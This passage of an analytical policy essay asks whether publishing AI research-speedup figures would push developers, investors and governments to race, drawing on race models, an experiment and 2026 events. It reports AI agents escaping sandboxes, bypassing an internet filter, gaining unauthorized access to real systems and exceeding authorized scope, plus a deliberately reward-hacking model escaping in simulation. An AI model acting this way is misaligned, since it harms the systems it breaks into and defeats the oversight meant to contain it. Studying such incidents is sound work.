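Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for four of the measurements, perhaps publishing figures only for the industry as a whole. The four are AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion attempts, the division of compute, and compute's share of research spending. Anthropic's prospectus has since allowed outsiders to estimate how the company divides its compute between research and customers, but the proposed measurement would be more detailed, separating training runs, experiments and internal use of AI agents.

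When an industry has only three leaders, industry-wide figures conceal less about each company than they seem to. If the published average research speedup is 2 and one company knows its own is 1.5, it can work out that the other two average 2.25, which tells it that it is behind but not which rival is ahead. Adding second-tier firms to the average would make this calculation less useful, but would also make the figure less informative about the frontier.

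Confidential figures are also harder to check. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate how much it has automated because it fears government intervention, and they suggest that independent organizations corroborate the results. The METR staff member's account on Planned Obsolescence shows the difficulty. METR had to justify in advance why any information it wanted to publish mattered for risk, so it had little chance of discovering problems nobody had thought of. Companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss all the evidence, and in one exercise a single employee had to keep the findings from their manager for three weeks. When the group could talk to more colleagues, those colleagues raised many considerations the group had missed. The writer still favours total transparency in principle, but acknowledges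 that it would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China.

Kokotajlo objects to leaving the judgment to a small informed group, even if its members are honest. He recalls that some Manhattan Project physicists feared the first test would ignite the atmosphere, did some calculations, argued, and decided it was safe. He expects an AGI project to face arguments with equally high stakes but fewer calculations and more speculation. The White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts, because any of them could leak.

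He adds that confidential disclosure to the government may strengthen secrecy. A president who hears of a dangerous project from a whistleblower might shut it down. But if the company has already briefed the president and persuaded him that the technology must stay out of Chinese hands, he is more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor. This is a prediction about political behaviour. A briefing to Congress, a court or an independent regulator would carry less of this risk.

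The AI Futures Project would trust a larger group more if it included academics and competing companies. Competitors understand the technology and have a reason to point out each other's recklessness, though all of them may resist rules for the whole industry. But confidential reporting is also supposed to keep information from competitors. Before sharing research methods with them, a government has to weigh their expertise against the help they would get. This is much less of a concern with staff-reported speedups, because a leading competitor would learn almost nothing it could use. Any good case for withholding those speedups has to rest on how other people would react.

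## Whether disclosure would make developers cut precautions

A headline figure doesn't give competitors a method to copy, but it can still alarm the people who decide how long to test a model and how closely to monitor it. The objection holds only if those people keep their precautions in place. Developers' actions in 2026 give some idea of how much faster they could go by cutting those precautions.

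### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each workload before letting it resume. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also halted reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, so that it could harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. RL trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at a task. OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued.

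OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. It suspended internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed the critical rating. The company had restarted the large RL run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It began releasing Astra two days later.

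The second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for public release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope, according to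 Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic's pauses were narrower. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations run by an outside partner. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that day that the company had halted cyber evaluations that could reach the internet. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had paused all external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. It had also paused its higher-risk RL environments, the tasks and scoring rules that models train on, for several weeks. It had been relying largely on one layer of defence and needed time to add others, including a classifier that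 blocks escape attempts before they happen. Most RL had resumed by the end of August.

Anthropic had also slowed itself down in the spring, before any of these incidents. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could vet them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features.

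Both companies could speed up again after these pauses without more chips or staff, so they had not been racing at maximum effort in every respect.

### How much speed a developer could gain

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work it monitors, so for every 100 chips running the models, about 20 more monitor them. A developer that switched the monitoring off could do a fifth more of that work on the same 120 chips. This is about twice the proportional gain Anthropic could have made by moving a quarter of its customers' compute to research, and the developer would lose no revenue. The figure applies only to monitored work, and OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

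Delays seem to have hurt OpenAI more than the expense of computing. Fortune (2026) cites experts who estimate that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million worth of compute to investigate the Hugging Face attack, a tiny fraction of the roughly $50 billion it has committed to compute for the year. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

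Even a developer that feared a rival would keep some precautions, because they also benefit the developer. During its April freeze, Anthropic repaired broken training tasks, which probably also made its models more useful. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Precautions that mainly protect other people are easier to give up. A company that withholds a finished model because it might help attackers loses sales, while most of the benefit goes to the people who would have been attacked. Freedman expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend partly on market pressure and partly on how hard it is for a company to verify that its own models behave as intended.

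The timing of the pauses gives the objection some support. Anthropic published detailed figures on its research speedup in June, and OpenAI still halted training that summer. Anthropic published more in mid-September, and OpenAI began its broader pause about a week later. If headline figures quickly made competitors abandon precautions, it would likely have happened then. But OpenAI was reacting to serious incidents, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have paused for longer if Anthropic had been further behind.

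### Precautions that depend on rivals

Anthropic's safety policy contradicts the premise more directly. The company once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, arguing in its new Responsible Scaling Policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

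Under such a policy, Anthropic's beliefs about its competitors help determine whether it stops. Credible evidence that OpenAI was close would give Anthropic a reason to continue, and evidence that OpenAI was far behind would remove that reason. The policy doesn't settle what Anthropic will do in practice, since Anthropic paused some training a few months after adopting it. Still, a leading developer has stated in writing that one of its most important precautions depends on how far along its rivals are.

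Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This suggests that the labs had been scaling about as fast as they could, which fits the objection's claim about effort. But Pachocki also presented that speed as a choice, hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace and saying that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

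Yet he also said that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other people's AI. By that argument, even a careful developer has reason to hurry when it learns that a less careful one has a stronger system.

Two public appeals from the industry also treat competition as what sets the pace of development. The Pacing the Frontier letter, published on 28 July, asks the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the letter's signatories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a commercially driven race to the bottom can make the risks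 of AI more acute, and that developers must improve their models more slowly.

Amodei has a commercial interest in the question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower race. That explanation doesn't apply to Zhao, whose company is not among the leaders. The appeals are credible evidence that people inside these companies feel pressure to hurry, though they don't show how much a rival's published figure adds to that pressure.

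### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

The best-known formal argument that disclosure makes competitors less careful comes from *Racing to the precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In their model, each team has some level of capability and gives up part of its advantage to be safe. The team with the most advantage left wins for certain, and only the winner's safety affects the chance of disaster. They compared teams that don't know anyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's, and found that the danger increased as teams knew more.

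A version with two labs and simple numbers shows why. Each lab's capability is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 2. Each lab chooses a level of precautions *s* from 0 to 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The lab with the higher score, capability minus *s*, wins, and each lab considers losing as bad as a disaster.

| What each lab knows | Precautions the winner takes | Chance of disaster |
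|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | all of them (*s* = 1) | 0% |
| Its own capability | half its capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | as much as its lead allows | 42% |

A lab that knows neither side's capability gains too little from cutting precautions, because the gap between the two labs is probably large and either could be ahead. When both capabilities are public, the leader knows exactly how much precaution it can take without losing its lead. If it is ahead by 0.2, it takes precautions of 0.2. If it is ahead by 1 or more, which happens in a quarter of races, it takes every precaution and there is no danger. So even in this model, disclosure does harm when it reveals that the race is close.

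In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck to the model, so the team with the most left over no longer wins for certain. They call a race decisive when greater capability makes winning much more likely. If the race is not very decisive, every team stays safe whatever it knows. As decisiveness rises, secrecy is at first the most dangerous condition, because a team that knows only its own capability may wrongly think it is behind and take risks to catch up. Public knowledge is the most dangerous only when the race is highly decisive.

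Luck matters because it reduces what a lab gains by cutting corners. Take two labs that know they are equal, and let a lab's chance of winning be

1 / (1 + e^(−*kd*))

where *d* is its advantage after precautions and *k* measures how decisive the race is. If *k* is 2, a lab that cuts its precautions from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 55%. But it now avoids disaster only nine times in ten, so its chance of winning safely slips from 50% to 49.5%, and it leaves its precautions alone. If *k* is 4, the same cut raises its chance of winning to 60% and its chance of winning safely to 54%. Both labs then cut, and they stop only at 0.5. For any *k* above 2 they end up at 2/*k*, so precautions almost vanish as the outcome becomes certain.

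Emery-Xu and his co-authors also consider a version of their model in which the loser's carelessness can contribute to a disaster. Weaker teams then take more care, because their choices matter even if they lose. But every team also gets less of the benefit of its own caution, and this second effect is stronger, so the overall danger rises. This version resembles frontier AI more closely than the original one, since an escaped agent can do damage whether or not its developer is ahead.

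How much a lead in the AI race matters depends partly on how much AI speeds up research. If automated research lets a small lead grow until nobody can catch up, today's capability largely determines the winner. A developer that publishes a very large speedup may convince its rivals that they are in this kind of race, where knowing each other's capabilities does the most harm. A modest figure would be reassuring because it would suggest that rivals can still catch up.

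Recent events suggest that a narrow lead can still be lost. In mid-September Karpf considered Anthropic the leader, two weeks after OpenAI had released a model that, according to Axios, was heralded as a "generational leap". Emery-Xu and colleagues also observe, in favour of openness, that top labs regularly publish their capabilities and still invest significantly in safety. This shows that publication doesn't drive precautions to zero, but the labs might have invested more if they hadn't published. Emery-Xu and colleagues caution against relying heavily on any single theoretical model, including their own.

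### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) partly tests these models with an experiment in which pairs of online participants acted as competing technology companies. In each round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had taken the most steps by the end won 100 units, worth £2.

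Unsafe choices put the winner at risk of a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had always played Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group, and one who had played Unsafe half the time had half that chance.

These rules strongly reward a single Unsafe move. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, two participants who always play Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, that participant wins by half a step and can expect about 103 units after allowing for the risk.

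Fernández Domingos and Han registered their two main hypotheses in advance, and both failed. They expected participants to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the share of Unsafe choices was 56% in both groups. They also expected participants' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play, and it did not. They later added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe more often, in 64% of rounds.

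Exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants bear on disclosure. In a roughly level race, people who had just played Safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of playing Unsafe next if their opponent had just played Unsafe. Falling behind was also associated with more Unsafe play, but less reliably. After both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third (*p* = 0.048), but the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the analysis left out the participant's first-round choice (*p* = 0.113). The pattern reversed after a participant had played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, with those who were ahead more likely to play Unsafe again.

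In a different statistical model, which the researchers had planned in advance to test risk appetite, the associations with the opponent's last move and with race position both narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that every choice depends on the whole history of the race, so these results don't show that one round's move caused the next.

The experiment cannot show whether disclosure makes companies less careful, because every participant could see their opponent's moves, progress and accumulated risk, and no group played without that information for comparison. The stakes were a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk, whereas a company's accident can harm the public and bring in regulators. A lead of half a step was enough to win the whole prize, which makes the game a highly decisive race, the kind in which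 Emery-Xu and his co-authors would expect public knowledge to be most dangerous.

The study does suggest a useful distinction between learning where a rival stands and learning how it behaves, because participants responded more consistently to an opponent's conduct than to their own position. Competitors can learn about a developer's position from its research speedup, and about its conduct from a record of its testing, monitoring and pauses. If companies react as the participants did, a developer that publishes only its speedup gives rivals a reason to hurry, while one that also shows it is keeping its precautions gives them a reason to keep theirs. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend transparency and credible commitments to safety, although they have not yet tested either.

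### Disclosure that makes developers more careful

In July 2026, a disclosure by one leading developer made another more careful. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic says this prompted the investigation that led it to report three incidents of its own nine days later. OpenAI's account of how its agents had escaped also persuaded Anthropic to strengthen its sandboxes. By the end of August, Anthropic had asked every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new security practices.

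Anthropic also used the details OpenAI had published to build a simulation of the attack. It deliberately trained a model on tasks that could be solved by cheating, and in the simulation that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Anthropic's production models did not behave this way to the same degree. Unlike a published research speedup, though, OpenAI's disclosure described an accident, from which other developers could learn about a danger they may share.

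Publicity about good practices can also spread them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei, who says he asks new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thinks the effects are usually good but suspects that some candidates name a practice only to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic's example, besides encouraging other companies to copy its precautions, encourages them to race towards superintelligence.

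Exposure can deter a company from cutting corners only if outsiders find out in time, and in August 2026 they did not know who had paused. On 14 August, Anthropic said that a developer following the safeguards in its latest risk report would not need to pause work on its most capable models. When OpenAI announced its own pause four days later, Axios described the two companies as publicly diverging. Anthropic did not disclose until 31 August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Until then, a competitor could easily have believed that Anthropic was training at full speed and shortened its own pause. Prompt disclosure of precautions would have removed that reason to hurry without revealing anything about research methods.

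A company can also be careless without knowing it. In a later assessment of the July incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Even if it had published every audit result in June, its competitors and the public would probably have missed the problem too.

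## Whether investors and second-tier firms would join the race

News about AI has drawn money and companies into the race several times since 2022. The objection's fourth premise is that a published research speedup would not do the same. Past cases are only a rough test of this premise, because most of the news that moved investors and second-tier firms concerned other things, such as a product suddenly gaining millions of users.

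### ChatGPT and Google's alarm

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and were moving teams to work on AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in early February 2023, and in April it merged its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind.

Google learned little about the technology from ChatGPT. Its own researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and it already had a chatbot called LaMDA that it had chosen not to release widely. Google was surprised by how many people wanted such a product, and that some of them might use it instead of a search engine. It had plenty of money and chips, but held back until a competitor's product threatened its main source of income.

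New investment took a few months longer. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest more in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion. By the end of June, Inflection AI in California had raised $1.3 billion, and Mistral AI in France, then only weeks old, had raised €105 million. Some of this would have happened without ChatGPT. Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019, Inflection was founded in early 2022, and GPT-4 would have impressed investors when it came out in March 2023.

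In a forum exchange about this period, Karnofsky and his opponent disagreed about how much such releases sped up AI. The opponent stressed how few companies were at the frontier. In mid-2023 nobody else had released models as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have kept selling the same product for longer. The opponent guessed that over nine months Anthropic's existence had brought transformative AI three to five months closer, mostly by leading OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. Each new competitor also shows investors that competing is possible.

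Karnofsky doubted that the effect was so large, and he pointed out that a later ChatGPT would also have delayed policymakers' attention, which matters to anyone who hopes regulation will slow AI down. Neither of them had measured anything. But Google's reorganization counts against Karnofsky's view that the established companies could simply have continued at about maximum speed, because Google had the resources to move that fast but did not choose to until ChatGPT appeared.

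ChatGPT is therefore good evidence that a visible success can attract new investment and prompt a company that was holding back to speed up. It is weak evidence that a figure for a competitor's research speed would do the same, because investors and Google were responding to customers, and such a figure doesn't take customers from other companies.

### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model reasons step by step before it answers, and it scored close to OpenAI's o1, then the best-known model of this kind. A month before the release, DeepSeek had put the computing cost of the final training run for R1's underlying model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights and published a paper on how it had trained the model, so R1's release was closer to a disclosure of research methods than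 ChatGPT's was.

The news at first made investors fear that good models would need fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost almost $600 billion in value. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon still announced bigger capital budgets for 2025 between 24 January and 6 February, though they must have prepared most of these plans before R1 came out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would bring some releases forward. It released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but Altman had promised that model before R1 came out.

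The largest new commitment came from Alibaba, a second-tier firm. On 24 February it pledged at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous decade. R1 may have encouraged this by showing that a Chinese company could come close to the frontier. But Alibaba had also just reported growing demand for its cloud services, so R1 was at most one reason.

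### Meta's superintelligence lab

Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers when they came out in April 2025. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. By August the unit had recruited more than 50 researchers and engineers, many of them from the leading AI developers, and Meta paused its hiring.

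The obvious explanation for Meta's hiring is that the company had fallen behind, as public tests showed. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, did mention self-improvement in a public letter that July, but he was referring to early signs of it in Meta's own systems. This supports the objection, because a company that sees AI speed up its own research doesn't need to learn from a competitor that this is possible. However, Meta went from a disappointing release to a team hired at record prices in only about four months. If a published research speedup did persuade such a company to race, it could react quickly.

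### Startups that automate AI research

The critics' worry best fits a group of startups whose investors are betting on research speedup itself. Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report from mid-October, reports that companies working on recursive self-improvement raised more than $3 billion within six months, and more than $5 billion since the start of the year.

| Company and round | Amount | Valuation | Talks or round first reported | Announced |
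|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Superintelligence, first round | $650 million | $4.65 billion | April 2026 | May 2026 |
| Mirendil, seed | $200 million | about $1 billion | March 2026 | June 2026 |
| Discovery Loop, seed | $1.2 billion | undisclosed; about $10 billion in early talks | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Mirendil, Series A | $1 billion | reportedly $5 billion | September 2026 | November 2026 |

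Recursive wants to build a system that runs experiments on itself and rewrites its own code. Alphabet's venture fund GV and Greycroft led its $650 million funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026). GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* gives the reasoning as "AI is code, and now AI can code", and adds that the industry needs new sources of progress besides training ever larger models.

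Mirendil plans to sell a system that does the work of an AI researcher. Its founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, left Anthropic in December 2025. *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) describes their pitch as selling what the big labs build for themselves and keep from others. In *Mirendil*, Hamid (2026) explained why the venture firm Kleiner Perkins invested. He saw "real signs of models doing meaningful AI research" for the first time, but did not mention any company's published figures.

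Andreessen Horowitz, the other lead investor, relied openly on inside knowledge. Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026) wrote in *Investing in Mirendil* that most major labs had already built an internal platform for automated research, and that Mehta had built the first version of Anthropic's, at first working alone. These investors learned what automated research can do from a person who had run it, so they would have had little use for a headline figure.

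Investors also seem to care more about the founders than the idea. Discovery Loop's four founders include Jeff Dean, who was chief scientist of Google DeepMind until August. In *Our Seed Round* (2026), Dean counts more than 200 individual investors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Less famous teams with similar aims raised far less. Autoscience, which wants to deploy hundreds of automated AI researchers, raised $14 million, according to R&D World's *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*. Deep Cogito, which is developing self-improving AI models, raised $43 million in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito raises $43M to develop self-improving AI models* (2026). If investors were mainly responding to news that AI speeds up AI research, these differences would probably be smaller.

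The venture firm Leonis Capital reached a similar view in a report that Sina Finance carried in Chinese in September 2026. Leonis compares the pricing of new research labs to an auction of the people leaving large companies, in which a popular funding round can itself justify a higher price in the next. It counts $94.3 billion invested in 119 such labs since 2024. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that The Economist counted only 29 labs founded in two years, with $23 billion. Both counts average about $0.8 billion per lab, so they differ mainly in which companies they include.

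Many of these labs don't work on automating AI research, yet they have raised similar sums. LeCun's AMI Labs, which works on models of the physical world, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*). Flapping Airplanes, which wants to train models with less data and computing power, raised $180 million in January 2026 and $1 billion later in the year (Ámbito, *Neolabs*). Its second round was 5.6 times the size of its first, compared with 5 times for Mirendil. General enthusiasm for AI labs could therefore explain the growth in Mirendil's funding without any special excitement about research speedups.

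Leonis also explains the enthusiasm. In most kinds of advanced technology, investors wait many years to learn whether a discovery will sell, but OpenAI and Anthropic have proved that an AI lab can turn a research advance into revenue within months. As with ChatGPT, commercial success is largely what attracts the money. A company cannot hide that success for long, and Anthropic had to report its own in detail when it listed its shares.

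Huxiu's report is the best evidence for the other side. One of the investors' reasons it lists is early signs that AI at the leading labs, once only a coding assistant, now runs experiments and processes their results. Few outsiders can know this unless the labs publish it or employees talk. An investor without a friend like Mehta may well have learned it from Anthropic's or OpenAI's posts.

### What followed the 2026 disclosures

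Most of the early money had arrived or was close to arriving before Anthropic published its detailed figures in June. In April, The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million* reported that Recursive had at least $500 million and that demand for its shares could double that. Mirendil was negotiating its seed round in March at a $1 billion valuation, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*. By the announcement on 24 June, the round had grown from $175 million to $200 million at the same valuation.

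Valuations rose after June. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Mirendil was discussing a valuation of $5 billion by September, and the Wall Street Journal gave the same figure when the round closed. Discovery Loop was reportedly in talks at about $10 billion in August, and by mid-October, according to Huxiu, it was seeking another round at $50 billion. Both companies' valuations thus increased about fivefold, at least on paper, while OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing their figures.

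Disclosure could have contributed to this, but both startups also had news of their own. Mirendil was training its first model during those months, and its investors may have seen the progress before the public did. The $50 billion was a price Discovery Loop hoped to get, and Dean mentioned neither a valuation nor a second round in his December announcement. None of the investors or founders credited Anthropic's or OpenAI's figures when they announced these deals, so nobody can confidently attribute any of the rounds to those figures.

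Second-tier firms in China also made announcements about self-improving AI. According to Huxiu, Tencent presented a research agent in July that it said could improve itself. ByteDance published three papers on the subject on 1 September, and Zhipu described its first practical work on it on 17 September, the day Anthropic announced that Claude led 26% of its AI research. On 22 September Xiaomi called its newest models a key step towards recursive self-improvement, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the path to artificial superintelligence.

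Alibaba's work began before the American disclosures, although these dates make it look like a reaction to them. Alibaba (2026) reported that its model Qwen3.8-Max had spent more than a month in fully automated runs, and that 33 cycles of experiments and corrections had raised its score on a widely used index of AI capability from 40 to 45. The runs must have started by late August, and OpenAI and Anthropic published their posts in September. Anthropic's June publication could still have encouraged Alibaba to try, as could the experience of Alibaba's own engineers.

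Disclosure may change what companies announce before it changes what they do. Once OpenAI and Anthropic report progress on self-improvement, a competitor with a similar project has a reason to talk about it too. Alibaba's shares rose about 5% on the day of its announcements, but these also included a new AI chip and plans for much larger models, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to investors' interest in self-improvement (Khaleej Times, *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%*, 2026).

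Startups have begun to publish their own research speedups. Dean writes that his company is "at least 10x as productive per person" as what its staff have seen elsewhere, and that agents have completed more than 5,000 automated improvement loops. He doesn't name the metrics behind the productivity claim. The same post invites people to apply for jobs, which suggests he expects the figure to attract talent. If such a figure attracts people to a company with 43 employees, an independently checked one from Anthropic should also persuade some people, though most likely to join or fund Anthropic.

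### Whether new entrants add anything

So far the startups are small next to the companies they hope to catch. The $3 billion that Huxiu counted over six months is about half of what Anthropic alone spent on compute for research and internal use in the first half of 2026, and the startups have to make it last more than six months. Recursive signed a multi-year contract with Amazon's cloud business for $410 million, according to Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026). Anthropic spends that much on research and internal computing in less than two weeks. If Dean is right about productivity, his 43 employees do the work of 430 people elsewhere, which is still far fewer than the 5,300 Anthropic employs.

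The startups also get much of what they use from the leaders. Dean and his co-founders left Google when they started Discovery Loop, and Neyshabur and Mehta left Anthropic. Recursive rents computing from Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers. Discovery Loop gets some of its capacity from Alphabet, which is also a small investor, according to newmoney's *Discovery Loop*. While chips are scarce, a startup that rents them leaves fewer for everyone else, much as in the contest model with a fixed world supply.

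Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, holds a stake in Anthropic, and has invested in Recursive, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. When it supplies one of these companies with chips that another could have used, it redistributes effort within the field. An outside investor who pays for a new data centre adds to the total effort, but only after a long wait for equipment.

A startup can also speed up the race without getting close to the leaders. Mirendil (2026) reports that one researcher, working with AI agents, trained a competitive coding model from scratch in three and a half months for less than $10 million in compute. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), the agents wrote more than 99% of the code, while the researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. The new model came second of five in the company's own test of how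 well models predict code. This suggests that AI is making it cheaper to enter the field, though it is far from proof that the model can compete with the leaders' products.

Mirendil now offers other organizations Lor, the platform it uses itself, which can run hundreds of agents for days. Bornstein and Aubakirova note that Anthropic blocked advanced AI research when it released its model Fable 5, and that large labs have little reason to sell such tools to competitors. If Lor works as advertised, second-tier firms could buy a research speedup that the leaders have kept to themselves. That speedup would come from the experience of two former Anthropic employees, so Anthropic could not have prevented it by keeping its headline figures secret.

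Large second-tier firms can add more than startups because they have their own money and sometimes their own chips. American export rules restrict Alibaba's access to Nvidia's best processors, so the firm is building an alternative. Wu expects mass production of a new chip in early 2027 and wants Alibaba's data centres to exceed 20 gigawatts by 2032, about ten times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Such capacity takes less from the leaders than a startup's rented chips do. But Alibaba already faces more demand than it can serve, and Wu says that supply chains limit how fast it can grow. It can respond quickly to news only by giving AI research a larger share of its existing capacity.

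### How close the followers are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the frontier. Chinese second-tier firms make many of these models, so the estimate roughly indicates how far such firms trail the leaders. But it compares only released models, and if the leaders' internal systems are another three to nine months ahead, as Kokotajlo guessed, the gap is about seven to thirteen months.

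A startup that wants to automate AI research can begin with an open model four months behind the frontier and spend its money on improving it. Bornstein and Aubakirova name a family of strong open models as one of two things that companies outside the big labs need, and say that Chinese models currently meet that need. If a research speedup were disclosed, many firms would therefore already have most of the tools to act on it.

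Whether the followers stay this close depends on who gets the speedup. Suppose a leader and a follower advance at the same pace, four months apart. The leader then becomes 1.9 times as fast, the increase METR estimated for Anthropic, while the follower's pace stays the same. After a year, the follower reaches the level the leader had reached almost eight months earlier, so the lag has roughly doubled. If the follower instead copies the leader's methods and speeds up equally, the lag shrinks to just over two months, because the follower needs less time to make the same progress.

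These two outcomes would affect the leaders very differently. Anthropic's safety policy makes a pause depend on whether the company has a significant lead, and a company four months ahead of its followers can keep its lead through a two-week halt like OpenAI's much more easily than through a six-month one. If disclosure helps followers copy a research speedup, it shortens the pause that a leader can take without losing its position. Even a headline figure can lead a second-tier firm to move chips and staff into automating research, and the firm could then develop similar methods itself. Alibaba, Xiaomi and several others had already begun this shift by September 2026, so fewer second-tier firms are left for the next disclosure to draw in.

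## Whether governments would speed the race or restrain it

A startup or second-tier firm can add only its own effort to the race, but a government can also change how much effort the leading developers are able to make. It can approve data centres and power lines faster, lend out public supercomputers, admit more foreign researchers, and buy so much AI that lenders will finance more chips. It can subsidize new memory plants, but it cannot quickly produce the memory chips that developers may be short of until about 2030. It can order every developer in its territory to slow down, which no company can do.

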